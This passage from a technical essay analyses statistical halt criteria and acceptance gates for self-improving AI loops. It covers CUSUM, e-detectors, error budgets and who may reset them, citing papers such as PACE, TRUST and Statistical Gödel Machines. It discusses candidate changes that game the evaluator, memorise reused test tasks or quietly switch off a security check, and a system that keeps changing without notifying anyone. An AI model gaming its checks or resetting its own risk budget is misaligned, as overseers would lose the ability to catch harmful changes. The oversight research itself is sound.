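The level h determines both kinds of error. In a healthy loop, the mean time to a false alarm is at least e<sup>h</sup> rounds. Once a fault has begun, the average delay before the halt is about h / I rounds, where I is the information gained per round. *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of the statistician Gary Lorden's work, explains how he derived both results in 1971. CUSUM is equivalent to starting a new test every round and halting when the evidence in any test reaches h. In a healthy loop, the likelihood ratio f<sub>1</sub>/f<sub>0</sub> has an average of 1, so each test has at most an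 e<sup>−h</sup> chance of ever reaching h. Lorden proved that if each test has at most a chance α of ever raising a false alarm, the first false alarm in the series takes at least 1/α rounds on average.

The table gives the levels and approximate delays for three targets. The delays in the middle column use the 0.1 nats from the connection example. Those in the last column use 0.005 nats, the information gained per round when a bell-shaped score distribution shifts by a tenth of its standard deviation.

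| Mean rounds to a false alarm, at least | Level h | Delay at 0.1 nats a round | Delay at 0.005 nats a round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 | 69 rounds | 1,382 rounds |
| 10,000 | 9.2 | 92 rounds | 1,842 rounds |
| 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 138 rounds | 2,763 rounds |

Reducing false alarms adds little delay, because the delay grows only with the logarithm of the target time between them. At 100 candidates a day, going from one false alarm every 10 days to one every 100 days lengthens the average delay from about 17 hours to 22. The strength of the signal affects the delay much more. The delay is inversely proportional to the information per round, so it is long for faint changes, as *Real-time financial surveillance via quickest change-point detection methods* (2015) also notes. Detecting the faint shift in the last column would take the example loop about two weeks even with the lowest h in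 the table. Improving the measurement will therefore usually speed up halts more than lowering the threshold.

Xie and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a simulated stream whose average shifts by a tenth of a standard deviation after 500 observations, too little to see by eye. With the threshold h at 2, CUSUM raised the alarm 60 observations after the change. With h at 1, it raised a false alarm at observation 112. Neither threshold would suit a long run, since an h of 2 guarantees an average of only 7 rounds before a false alarm, and the result from a single simulated stream can be due to luck.

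Lorden also showed that, when false alarms are rare, no other method with the same mean time to a false alarm has a substantially shorter worst-case average delay. In 1986 George Moustakides proved that CUSUM is exactly optimal by this measure if its level is set to meet the target precisely. Both results assume independent observations and known distributions before and after the change. The e<sup>h</sup> bound tends to give a higher level than necessary, so engineers with many healthy runs to replay could find a lower one that still meets their target.

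Unlike a count per calendar day, CUSUM can detect a cluster of attempts that spans midnight. Under the earlier rule of three attempts in a day, two attempts shortly before midnight and two shortly after would not halt the loop. CUSUM with h at 6.9 would halt it, provided that no more than 19 quiet candidates came in between. CUSUM is unsuitable for a single grave event, such as turning off a security check, which should halt the loop at once no matter how quiet the previous month has been. Such events need a rule that uses only the latest observation, such as the Shewhart chart used in factories. Xie and colleagues note that the Shewhart chart is the best method for catching a change at the moment it occurs, but it is slow to find small, lasting changes because it ignores past observations.

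A fault that affects only one kind of task can also disappear in an average over all tasks. Li simulated a drop in quality limited to one topic, using a cheap judge to score every item and a better one to score a sample. A monitor that tracked the topics separately detected the drop, but one that pooled them never did, even when the better judge scored 30% of the items. Separate tracking requires a higher threshold to keep the overall false-alarm rate the same, but the increase is again only logarithmic in the number of monitors. Splitting one CUSUM into 20 adds ln 20, or 3.0, to the threshold h, so at 0.1 nats per round, detection takes 30 more rounds of the affected kind of task.

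### Detectors that assume less

To use CUSUM as described, engineers must know what a fault would look like, and often they don't. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) instead runs CUSUM on "surprise", a measure of how unusual an agent's behaviour is compared with healthy runs, so its alarms can be fitted without examples of failure. However, the e<sup>h</sup> bound applies to likelihood ratios, so engineers need to test the threshold for total surprise on further healthy runs.

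Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2022), in *E-detectors*, developed a method that keeps the guarantee without needing either distribution. It builds on e-values, measures of evidence that stay valid however often one looks, and works like a series of bets that the loop has gone wrong. One version updates a pot of money M after each round by the formula

M<sub>n</sub> = (1 + M<sub>n−1</sub>) × (1 + λ<sub>n</sub>r<sub>n</sub>).

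Each round adds one unit to the pot. The pot then grows or shrinks according to the return r on the new observation and the size λ of the bet. The software must set λ before it receives that observation, and r must average zero or less in a healthy loop. After n healthy rounds the pot therefore holds at most n units on average, so a much larger pot is evidence that the loop is no longer healthy. If the loop halts when the pot reaches b units, the mean time to a false alarm is at least b rounds.

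For the connection example, let r be 0.99 when a candidate attempts a connection and −0.01 when it doesn't. With λ at 7.07, an attempt multiplies the pot by 8 and a quiet candidate multiplies it by 0.93. These are the same likelihood ratios CUSUM used, but the guarantee now holds even if the candidates are not independent. It requires only that, given everything that has happened so far, the chance of an attempt in a healthy loop never exceeds 1%. After a long quiet stretch the pot settles at about 13 units, and three attempts in a row would take it past 1,000.

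Shin and colleagues tested the method on eight seasons of Cleveland Cavaliers basketball results. They defined the poor early form as an average score difference of −1 or lower, assumed only that no game would end with a difference above 80 points, and set the mean time to a false alarm at 1,000 games or more. The detector raised its alarm in the 2014–15 season, after the star player LeBron James had returned. The method needed no model of how basketball scores vary. This is also useful for a development loop, because nobody has a good model of how its test scores vary.

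A halting rule can have a long mean time to a false alarm and still raise many false alarms early. For example, a rule that halts a healthy loop in the first round with 90% probability, and otherwise waits until round 10,000, has a mean time to a false alarm of about 1,001 rounds, but it would be useless. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, rules out this behavior for e-detectors by proving that, with a threshold of b, the chance of a false alarm within the first t rounds is at most t/b. A threshold of 1,000 therefore allows at most a 10% chance in the first 100 rounds. Engineers who often restart a loop should ask for this stronger guarantee, because each restart repeats the early rounds.

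The remaining difficulty is choosing what to measure when the output is text or code. A narrow measure, such as the number of connection attempts, responds quickly to the fault it was designed for but misses others, while a broad one covers more faults but responds slowly. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that revises its measure as data arrive. Before each observation, the monitor uses earlier ones to choose a function that should score higher if the data have changed. It then compares the new observation's score with the average score on a calibration set of examples from before any change. The choice of function must not depend on the calibration set, or the comparison would be biased.

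Zhou and colleagues found that adaptive monitors detected changes faster than fixed ones at the same false-alarm level on three sets of text and image data, including records from an AI system that writes clinical notes. Their guarantee is exact only in the limit of a very large calibration set, though 30 examples were enough to control false alarms in the experiments. It also assumes independent observations, but candidates in a development loop are not independent because many descend from the same incumbent and share its code. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that for language models the relevant change may be in how each observation depends on the ones before it. It also points to work on multi-agent systems, where a fixed baseline may be inadequate because the agents learn.

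### What the null hypothesis protects against

A statistical test keeps a default claim, called the null hypothesis, unless the evidence against it is strong enough. The test limits the chance of rejecting this claim when it is true, but not the chance of keeping it when it is false. It therefore limits false alarms if the null hypothesis is "all is well", and missed detections if the null hypothesis is "something is wrong".

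*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) summarises E-valuator, a method that uses the first kind of null. A second model scores each step of a language model's work, and the null hypothesis is that the run will end in a correct answer. With the error rate set at 5%, the method raises an alarm at some point in at most 5% of successful runs. A monitor that never raised an alarm would also satisfy this guarantee, but it would miss every failed run.

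*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) monitors a question-answering model with few human labels by having another model supply the rest. The method guarantees a limit on the false-alarm rate, which stayed below the 15% target throughout the experiment. The guarantee does not cover how quickly alarms are raised, which was faster with stronger labelling models.

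The choice of null can reverse a decision without any change in the data. Suppose a company can tolerate some minor fault in up to 1% of candidates, and reviewers inspect 50 candidates chosen at random and find no fault. If the null is "the rate is at most 1%", the loop continues because the inspections give no evidence against that null. If the null is "the rate is at least 1%", the loop stays halted, because a loop with a rate of exactly 1% would pass 50 inspections about 60% of the time. The reviewers would need 299 inspections without a fault to reject this second null at the 5% level, which is three days of the loop's output. Testing against the null that something is wrong is the statistical form of stopping by default, and both hold up the loop until there is enough evidence to continue. The same choice arises in acceptance gates that use e-values.

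A null hypothesis of "nothing has changed", as in the method of Zhou and colleagues, is a poor fit for a loop meant to change the system, because a large improvement would violate it just as a fault would. A one-sided null avoids this by specifying what counts as worse. For example, Li monitors whether average quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, has fallen more than 0.05 below a healthy level. The margin allows for errors in estimating that level, but it also means that a lasting fall of 0.04 counts as healthy, and no amount of data will reliably trigger an alarm for it.

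Some tests limit the rates of both false alarms and missed detections. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, from the 1940s, adds up the same log-likelihood ratios as CUSUM but without the reset. It ends with a finding of a fault if the total reaches an upper boundary and of no fault if it reaches a lower one. In the connection example, boundaries at +3.0 and −3.0 keep each error rate at about 5% or below. The test would take about 30 rounds on average to confirm the fault and about 58 to confirm a healthy loop.

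These limits apply only to the two attempt rates that the engineers specified, 1% and 8%. If the true rate is between them, the total may take a long time to cross either threshold, and *Beyond boundaries* notes that the test can then need more observations than one with a fixed sample size. To address this, Lorden in 1976 combined two one-sided tests designed around an intermediate value. In his calculations for normally distributed data, the combined test was more than 99% as efficient as the best possible test.

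### Estimating the miss rate with planted faults

Operators discover false alarms when they investigate a halt and find nothing wrong. A missed detection causes no halt to investigate, so to measure the miss rate, operators have to insert known harmful changes, unmarked, among the ordinary candidates and count how many the detector catches.

A detector that catches all 60 planted faults could still miss about 5% of such faults. If it misses a fraction m of them, its chance of catching 60 out of 60 is (1 − m)<sup>60</sup>, which is still 5% when m is 4.9%. The upper limit on the miss rate is therefore 4.9% at the usual 95% confidence level, and a single miss in 60 raises it to about 7.7%. For a test without misses, the limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of planted faults. Showing that the miss rate is below 1% takes 299 planted faults without a miss. To support the 90% detection rate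 assumed for the example loop, operators would need at least 29 planted faults, all caught.

In Li's experiments, a monitor based on e-values detected a switch from one version of the judge model to another in all 60 runs. This puts the miss rate for that switch below about 5%, but every run involved the same switch, so the results can't show how often the monitor would miss a different one. Li also tried a Page–Hinkley detector, a close relative of CUSUM, after calibrating it carefully on streams without changes. It stayed within its false-alarm budget but caught a real shift towards more lenient scoring only 8% of the time. An operator who had checked only the false alarms would have thought it was working well.

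Planted faults give an accurate miss rate only if they resemble real ones. Engineers tend to plant the faults they have thought of, which are also the faults they built the detector to find, so the measured miss rate is likely to be too low. It helps if people who have not seen the detector write the planted faults. Each repaired version of the detector also needs a fresh set. If engineers repair the detector after each miss and rerun the same 60 faults, it will eventually catch all 60, whatever its true miss rate.

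## Accepting a change on statistical evidence

Halt criteria are for the few candidates that may be dangerous. Every other candidate goes through the acceptance gate, where most loops keep it if its score went up. Because scores are noisy, these loops also keep some candidates that have no effect or make the system worse.

Suppose the example loop tests each candidate and the incumbent on the same 40 tasks, and on 10 of them only one of the two succeeds. If the candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent, each of those 10 tasks is a coin toss, and the candidate still finishes ahead 38% of the time. With 100 such candidates a day, the loop would adopt about 38 useless changes. A worse candidate that has only a 40% chance of winning each of the 10 tasks finishes ahead 17% of the time.

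These adoptions are false acceptances. The term usually means adopting a candidate that is no better than the incumbent, though some studies count only candidates that are worse by a stated margin. Many false acceptances only waste computation, but some introduce harmful changes. A patch that switches off a security check without affecting the score passes as often as any other change with no real gain. If all 73 harmful candidates that the example loop generates in a year were like this patch, the loop would adopt about 28 of them.

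*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) measured the problem on language models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. A separate model proposed edits to the system prompt, and the gate compared scores on the same 40 problems every round. An acceptance counted as false if the edit did not raise accuracy on another 120 problems that the gate never used. When no real gain was available, the higher-score rule accepted 13 to 21 edits per run, of which 72% to 100% were false, and the most fragile agent lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy.

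A larger test set only partly solves this, because it takes four times as many tasks to halve the noise, and the number of comparisons keeps growing as long as the loop runs.

### How an e-value gate works

An e-value gate adopts a candidate only after enough evidence has built up in its favour. For each task, let X be 1 if only the candidate solves it, −1 if only the incumbent does, and 0 if they do equally well. Partial credit also works, as long as X stays between −1 and 1. The evidence E starts at 1, and the software multiplies it by 1 + λX after each task:

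E = (1 + λX<sub>1</sub>) × (1 + λX<sub>2</sub>) × … × (1 + λX<sub>n</sub>).

The gate accepts the candidate as soon as E reaches 1/α, where α is the allowed chance of a false acceptance. If the tasks run out first, it rejects the candidate. The number λ, between 0 and 1, determines how much each task changes E.

With λ = 0.5, a win multiplies E by 1.5 and a loss halves it. At α = 0.05, E must reach 20 to pass the gate. Seven straight wins give 17.1 and eight give 25.6, so eight are enough. If the candidate loses one comparison, it needs ten wins.

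If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, X averages zero or less, so no multiplication raises E on average, and E averages at most 1 whenever the gate stops. If more than 5% of such candidates reached 20, they alone would push that average above 1, so at most 5% can. This guarantee, known as Ville's inequality, holds for any stopping rule, so the software may check E after every task. Because the null hypothesis is that the candidate is no better, α limits false acceptances but does not limit missed improvements.

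How often the gate misses real improvements depends heavily on λ. With λ = 0.5, E tends to grow only if the candidate wins more than 63% of the disagreements. A candidate that wins 60% is a real improvement, but E typically shrinks by about 3% per disagreement, so the gate will probably refuse it. With λ = 0.2, E typically grows by 2% per disagreement for the same candidate and reaches 20 after about 150 disagreements. Engineers who don't know what gains to expect can run several values of λ side by side and average the resulting E's, provided they fix the values and their weights beforehand.

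ZayxShawn tested the gate with λ = 0.5 and α = 0.05 on a task with one large improvement hidden among noisy proposals. The higher-score rule accepted three or more edits per run on average, and 30% to 42% of those acceptances were false. The gate accepted only the real improvement in every run, and it used about 18% fewer evaluations because it stopped each comparison early. When the available gain was smaller, about 18 percentage points, the gate captured 14 points. The higher-score rule captured all 18, but 17% of its acceptances were false. An ordinary paired test with a fixed sample size did as well as the e-value gate in the main comparison, so most of the benefit there came from requiring any statistical evidence, not from using e-values.

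The 5% limit in *PACE* applies to each candidate separately. If the example loop tested 100 worthless candidates a day, it could still accept five of them a day on average. The expected number of adoptions among the 73 patches that leave the score unchanged would fall from 28 a year to at most about 4.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

A stricter guarantee limits the chance of even one false acceptance in the entire run. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof in Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with a statistical test. It counts an acceptance as false if the true gain is zero or negative. Wu, Yin and colleagues have since revised the framework.

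Their method uses an error budget, a total chance of false acceptance, δ, which the loop divides among its tests. One way to divide it without knowing how many tests there will be is to give the k-th test

α<sub>k</sub> = δ / [k(k + 1)].

These levels add up to at most δ however long the loop runs, because 1/[k(k + 1)] equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1) and the intermediate terms cancel. The table shows the schedule's requirements for δ = 0.05 and λ = 0.5.

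| Test | Level α<sub>k</sub> | Evidence needed | Straight wins needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.025 | 40 | 10 |
| 2nd | 0.0083 | 120 | 12 |
| 10th | 0.00045 | 2,200 | 19 |
| 40th | 0.00003 | 32,800 | 26 |
| 100th | 0.000005 | 202,000 | 31 |

The theorem of Wu and colleagues bounds the probability of ever making a false acceptance at δ. It requires that, given everything known before each test, a candidate that is no better has at most an α<sub>k</sub> chance of passing. Adding up these chances gives the bound. The tests do not have to be independent, and the loop may use earlier results to choose the next candidate.

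Each test keeps its level only if several conditions hold. The software must fix the candidate, the incumbent, the scoring rule and α<sub>k</sub> before it draws the test data. Every test it starts uses up its share of the budget, even if the candidate fails or the machine crashes halfway. Candidates must be unable to alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of the budget. The loop must install exactly what it tested. For example, a test of one trained model does not show that the training recipe will produce a better model next time.

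If the objective also stays the same, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true score never falls. This guarantee places no limit on rare disasters that the score doesn't measure, and a harmful change that raises the true score will pass more reliably as evidence accumulates.

### What the simulations found

Wu and colleagues tested the gate on a numerical task where they knew the true value of every change. The software estimated the integrals of 36 functions, and seven settings controlled how finely it divided them. The score was the share of the 36 answers within a given error tolerance. They simulated 2,000 runs of 40 rounds for each of two tolerances. A quick screen compared each candidate with the incumbent on eight tasks. One version of the loop adopted every candidate that passed the screen. The other versions followed the screen with a longer confirmation test of up to 1,024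 comparisons.

| Tolerance and gate | Runs with a false acceptance | Final score | Comparisons per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001, screen only | 76.5% | 75.8% | 320 |
| 0.001, each test at 5% | none observed | 77.7% | 2,634 |
| 0.001, error budget | none observed | 77.7% | 2,848 |
| 0.0001, screen only | none observed | 61.0% | 320 |
| 0.0001, each test at 5% | none observed | 61.0% | 859 |
| 0.0001, error budget | none observed | 61.0% | 1,021 |

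At the looser tolerance, the budgeted gate had no false acceptances in 2,000 runs, but it used 8.9 times as many comparisons as the screen. Zero cases in 2,000 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.19%. Every run that failed under screening had adopted a change that lowered the score, so the gate prevented real losses. Testing each candidate at 5%, without a budget for the run, worked equally well and used fewer comparisons than the gate. At the stricter tolerance, neither confirmation test improved on the screen, despite the extra comparisons.

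The budget looked worse in a second simulation, which mixed helpful, useless and harmful candidates in four settings. False acceptances occurred in 0.15% to 0.20% of runs with the budget and 3.35% to 3.95% with separate 5% tests, but the budgeted loop used more comparisons and finished with a lower score in all four settings. Where the largest available gain was 0.10, it accepted only about a quarter as many real improvements as the loop with separate tests. Nearly all the false acceptances it avoided were of useless changes, since at most one run in 2,000 with separate 5% tests adopted a change that lowered the score.

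This loss of improvements reflects a fall in power, the chance that a test accepts a real improvement. For a candidate with a true gain of 0.10 and a limit of 512 comparisons, power was 28.7% at the 5% level and 4.6% at the stricter level used for the tenth test. Part of the problem was that Wu and colleagues had set λ to 0.2, which is slightly too high for a gain of 0.10 and tends to make E shrink. But they calculated that no test limited to 512 comparisons could exceed 14.6% power at the stricter level, so a better test could not have solved the whole problem.

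More comparisons would restore the power. Wu and colleagues give a formula for the number sufficient for a conservative fixed-sample test. To accept a gain of 0.02 with 80% probability, the formula gives about 45,000 comparisons at the 5% level and 82,000 at the level of the tenth test. Halving the gain would quadruple either number, so in most loops the number of comparisons needed depends more on the expected size of the improvements than on the number of tests already run.

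The time spent on comparisons also has to be weighed against the time spent producing a candidate. In a demonstration, Wu and colleagues trained an image classifier and twice tried to improve it with a different learning rate. In the first test, the new model won 3,941 disagreements with the incumbent and lost 954, so the loop adopted it. In the second, the split was 401 to 405, and the loop kept the incumbent even though the candidate had looked 0.4 points better in development. Each test took about half a minute, compared with about four hours for all the training and development runs. The demonstration shows that the procedure can run, but two attempts are too few to establish how often it errs.

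### Limiting the proportion of bad acceptances

A loop that makes 200 useful changes and one useless one fails the standard of Wu and colleagues. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) proposes a method called TRUST that instead limits the false evolution rate, the expected proportion of accepted changes that are bad. A change counts as bad in this guarantee if it lowers the true score by at least a margin ε.

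TRUST becomes less strict as the loop accepts more changes. If B is the remaining budget, R the number of changes accepted so far and ρ the share of the budget to spend, the level for the next test is

α = ρ × B × (R + 1).

The test then uses only α / (R + 1) of the budget, because one bad acceptance among ten is a smaller proportion than one among two. With a total budget of 0.30 spread evenly over 30 rounds, the level α is 0.01 until the first acceptance, 0.02 after it and 0.06 after five, up to a preset cap. In the Statistical Gödel Machine, the level would have fallen to about 0.00005 by the thirtieth test.

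A language model reads the history and the proposed change, then raises or lowers ρ within set limits. The guarantee holds even if the model chooses badly, because the software deducts the amount required by the chosen ρ from the budget before the test begins. Poor choices can still waste the budget on weak candidates.

Gao and colleagues compared gates on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark. They used two language models and ran the loop, which changed the models' harness, five times for 30 rounds on each combination. For these results, they counted every accepted change that failed to improve the true score, however small the loss.

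| Gate, average over the six combinations | Accepted changes that were no better | Final gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Higher score | 45.59% | 23.64 |
| *PACE* | 1.11% | 22.40 |
| TRUST | 2.78% | 24.84 |

TRUST had the highest average gain, but it led the higher-score rule by only 1.2 points and finished behind it in two of the six combinations. Its clearer benefit was stability. Under the higher-score rule, the average run at some point fell 4.96 points below an earlier version, compared with 0.05 under TRUST. TRUST accepted between 11% and 21% of the real improvements it evaluated, compared with between 38% and 60% for the higher-score rule, but made up for this by seldom losing earlier gains.

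The 2.78% figure rests on very few events. The published averages and standard errors imply that all of TRUST's false acceptances came from two of its 30 runs. Gao and colleagues also tested two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine, one of which never accepted a change, while the other accepted a total of three across all its runs. Both used conservative tests on a pool of at most 200 validation tasks, so the low number of acceptances reflects the test and the amount of data as well as the error budget.

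The measured rate was also much better than the theorem guarantees. With the experiment's settings, the guarantee allows 30% of accepted changes to lose 10 points or more each. It does not limit smaller losses, so a loop could accept ten changes that each lose 9 points without violating the guarantee.

### Reused test data

The argument for an e-value gate holds only if a worthless candidate has no advantage on the test tasks. Reusing tasks undermines this condition, because a proposing model that was shown last round's failures can write a change that fixes those tasks and helps with nothing else. Using fresh tasks for every test would avoid the problem, but few loops have a steady supply of new tasks with known answers.

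TRUST makes the test harder in proportion to reuse. The software converts each score difference D to Y = (1 + D) / 2, which lies between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.10, an unacceptable candidate averages at most 0.45 on new tasks. If the next task has a probability ζ of being one that the gate has used before, the software raises this boundary to

0.45 + ζβ,

where β is the allowance for reuse. The evidence grows only when Y exceeds the boundary. Gao and colleagues set β to 0.01, which amounts to assuming that reused tasks flatter an unacceptable candidate by no more than 2 percentage points.

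The correction depends on that assumption. A candidate that has memorised the answers to old tasks could gain far more than 2 points on them, and the guarantee would then fail. Gao and colleagues say they cannot determine the right β from data. They tried several values in one of the six combinations. With no correction, 23.3% of accepted changes were no better. This fell to 10% at β = 0.01 and to zero at 0.03, but values above 0.01 did not improve the final gain and eventually reduced it. Engineers could estimate how much reusing tasks inflates scores in their own loop by scoring a sample of candidates on both reused and fresh tasks, and then choose a β comfortably above the difference.

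Wu and colleagues handle the reuse of test data by making a narrower claim. In their image experiment, they chose each candidate first, then tested it on 25,000 images drawn at random from a fixed pool of about 50,000. The result is valid for accuracy on that pool, even if the same image appears in several tests. It is not evidence about other images, so a loop that gradually overfits to the pool could keep passing tests without improving outside it.

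ZayxShawn reuses 40 problems without correcting for the reuse. The *PACE* guarantee assumes that a worthless candidate wins at most half of its disagreements, regardless of earlier results. ZayxShawn leaves the effect of reuse over a whole run to be checked by experiment.

### Gradual decline in medical software

A gate that tolerates small losses can let a system decline even when every change it accepts meets its criterion. Biostatisticians studied this problem for medical software several years before self-improving agents made it pressing. In 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration proposed letting manufacturers of diagnostic software deploy updates without a new review if the updates passed a procedure it had approved in advance. In *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) examined how such a procedure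 should work.

Under one definition, an update is acceptable if no performance measure falls by more than a set margin and at least one improves. Losses within the margin can add up over successive updates, as they do when a halt criterion compares each version only with the previous one. With a margin of 2 percentage points, for example, every update could lower the share of sick patients detected by 1.9 points, as long as it also slightly reduced false alarms among healthy people. This is called bio-creep, a term from drug trials, where a series of treatments, each "not much worse" than the last, can end with one far worse than the first.

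In simulations by Feng and colleagues, bio-creep occurred regularly under simple policies that tested every update at the same significance level. Comparing updates with the original version instead of the current one prevents unlimited decline, but it still lets the software lose all its gains since approval. Feng and colleagues therefore designed two policies with error budgets. One limits the expected number of bad approvals, and the other limits ratios of bad approvals. Both reduced bio-creep without blocking many useful updates.

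These policies assume a constant patient population and fresh test data. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the error control holds only if the data are independent and come from the same distribution over the whole period. That condition would fail for a coding agent whose users bring new kinds of work.

### Guarantees for agents that change their own harness

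Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, address a related weakness: a change may fix failed tasks and break tasks that used to work. Their gate measures the two effects separately. If Z is the share of tasks the agent now fails, L the contribution of those tasks to the gain in overall score, and D the average size of the change on tasks it now solves, then

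overall gain ≥ L − (1 − Z) × D.

The gate counts the largest D it allows entirely as loss. For an agent that fails 40% of its tasks, with D limited to 0.05, the failed tasks must contribute a gain of more than 0.03 (0.6 × 0.05), plus an allowance for measurement error. This sets a minimum gain for each accepted change. If the test data is refreshed after each adoption, the total true gain over the whole run is at least the sum of these minimums, except with a small probability that engineers set in advance.

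Because of this caution, the gate stops accepting changes above a certain score. For example, if the agent fails only 10% of its tasks and the measurement errors add up to 0.06, the gate cannot accept any further change once the overall score reaches 0.895. Cai and colleagues show that measuring each candidate's actual losses allows progress beyond this point, but it requires more and more test runs. In the worst case, the minimum number of runs doubles each time the gap to a perfect score halves.

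*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds a gate like that of Wu and colleagues into a larger system called SEA. The gate calculates the lowest plausible gain from a change to the harness and subtracts a penalty for how much the change shifts the distribution of scores. It also records every decision and the budget spent. The statistical parts have published proofs, but Sengupta says the safety of the combination is unproven because the agent generates the data the gate relies on. On two strong models, SEA solved four or five more of 52 software problems than a control version. Sengupta left the gate out of those runs to save time, so they are not evidence that it works.

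The table compares what each method guarantees when its conditions hold.

| Method | What it limits | What counts as an error | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PACE*, ZayxShawn | The chance of an error for each candidate | No real gain | A worthless candidate wins at most half its disagreements |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Wu and colleagues | The chance of any error in the whole run | No real gain | Valid new test draws, with every test counted |
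| TRUST, Gao and colleagues | The expected proportion of accepted changes that are errors | A loss of at least ε | Reused tasks flatter candidates by no more than β allows |
| Medical update policies, Feng and colleagues | The expected number or ratios of errors | An update outside the acceptable range | A constant population and fresh data |
| Two-part harness gate, Cai and colleagues | The chance that the total gain falls below a calculated minimum | A gain below the minimum for that change | Valid error estimates and refreshed test data |
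| SEA, Sengupta | Nothing proven for the combined system | A loss larger than a small tolerance | Not established |

For the example loop, limiting the chance of error on each candidate is not enough, because the loop tests 36,500 candidates a year and could wrongly accept many of them. Limiting the chance of making any error at all suits changes that are hard to undo or that many later versions will build on. Limiting the proportion of accepted changes that are useless works better for edits that are easy to make and reverse, where missing most improvements would do more harm than keeping a few useless changes.

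### When a spent budget should halt the loop

A gate that refuses every change makes no false acceptances, but it also prevents any improvement. In the numerical experiment by Wu and colleagues, refusing every change kept the score at 47%, compared with about 78% for the budgeted gate. Refusals therefore don't indicate danger, but a loop can go on testing for weeks after it has lost any realistic chance of accepting an improvement.

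Under the k(k + 1) schedule, the budget never quite reaches zero, so engineers have to decide when to treat it as spent. Wu and colleagues prove that if each test can gather only a limited amount of evidence, a loop that runs forever will accept only finitely many changes. Their proof gives no useful date for the last one, so power, the chance of accepting a real gain, is a more practical guide. For a gain of 0.10 and 512 comparisons, power was 23.6% in the first test, 15.1% in the second, 4.6% in the tenth and 1.0% in the fortieth. If engineers want power of at least 10% for such a gain, they would treat the budget as spent before the tenth test.

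At that point the loop should stop adopting changes. If nothing else in the system is changing, it can end the search and report that its budget ran out. It should halt and wait for a person if anyone wants it to continue, or if some changes do not pass through the gate. The second case arises in SEA. When one component's budget runs out, it freezes the model that scores the agent's strategies but keeps updating the agent's choice among them. When the budget for harness changes runs out, SEA keeps the current harness without notifying anyone.

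A long run of refusals can justify a halt even if plenty of budget remains. Suppose the example loop normally accepts 5% of its candidates, and that candidates are independent. The chance that the next 90 all fail is about 1%. If the acceptance rate stayed at 5%, a rule that halts after 90 straight refusals would raise a false alarm about once every 2,000 candidates, or every 20 days. Because a shrinking α lowers the normal acceptance rate, engineers should recalculate the limit as the budget runs down.

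The reviewers then need to find out whether the loop has stopped producing good candidates or the gate can no longer detect them. Cai and colleagues tested a way to do this on a benchmark of data-science programming problems. They generated 96 outputs with each of three methods and re-evaluated them on tasks that neither the generator nor the gate had used. Between 26% and 39% met the target for improvement, but the gate had passed only 2 of 96 from one method and none from the other two. The uncertainty in those shares is large, and the target was loose enough that meeting it does not prove an overall gain.

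One rejected candidate shows how the gate can miss an improvement. The gate required the lower limit of the estimated gain on failed tasks to be at least 0.05. The first test estimated a gain of 0.146, but with only 48 tasks the lower limit was 0.038, so the candidate was rejected. Fresh runs on other tasks later put the lower limit at 0.055. A broken test can also cause a sudden run of rejections, so reviewers should first check that the incumbent still gets its usual score. If they then find many missed improvements, the loop needs more test data. If they find almost none, more data won't help, and they should change how the loop generates candidates or end the search.

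### Who may reset the budget

The quickest way to get a stalled loop moving again is to reset its error budget, which immediately restores the power of its tests but removes the guarantee limiting false acceptances over the whole run. If a 5% budget resets every week and the weeks are independent, the chance of at least one false acceptance in a year can reach 93%. If the budget resets after every test, as in *PACE*, the only remaining limit is on the chance of falsely accepting each candidate.

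A crash can accidentally reset the budget if the count of tests is kept in memory, because the count goes back to one. Wu and colleagues therefore require the loop to permanently record the level of each test before it sees any results. Otherwise the loop could abandon a test that was going badly and start again without using up any budget. Resubmitting refused candidates has a similar effect, because each new test gives a worthless candidate another chance to pass. SEA allows a limited number of resubmissions in some cases, and each should use up budget like any other test.

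A reset needs a human reason because the budget measures how much risk people have agreed to accept, which the loop can't restore by itself. New test data can be a good reason, but it only makes future tests valid and does not remove bad changes that the loop has already adopted. Before granting a new budget, reviewers should compare the incumbent with the version from the start of the old budget, on tasks that the loop has never used, and return to that version if the incumbent is no better. They should also record the total risk across both budgets, since two budgets of 5% allow up to a 10% chance of a false acceptance. A lack of new improvements is not a sufficient reason for a reset, because a correctly working gate also refuses every candidate when none is better.

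## When the measurement behind the criterion fails

Error budgets and e-values limit how often a loop is misled by noise in its score, but they do not make the score measure the right thing. A loop with a flawed evaluator can stay within its error budget while the system gets worse, and a halt criterion based on the same evaluator will not trigger. There is an argument that continued search makes this problem grow:

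1. A halt criterion responds only to what its evaluator measures.
2. Selection favours candidates that exploit the evaluator's errors, along with candidates that are really better.
3. The longer the loop searches, the weaker the link between a good score and true quality, so a criterion based on the score becomes less reliable.

Almost by definition, a criterion cannot respond to something nobody measures. But a loop can measure several things, and a mistake in the scoring code does not affect a count of attempted network connections. The argument therefore applies most strongly to criteria that rely on the same score used to select candidates. Experiments would have to show whether selection exploits errors and, if it does, how quickly reliability declines.

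### How over-optimising a proxy works

Suppose a candidate's measured score is its true quality plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves centred on zero. Some candidates with high scores are good and others are lucky. On average, the true quality of a candidate with measured score s is

s × V<sub>true</sub> / (V<sub>true</sub> + V<sub>noise</sub>),

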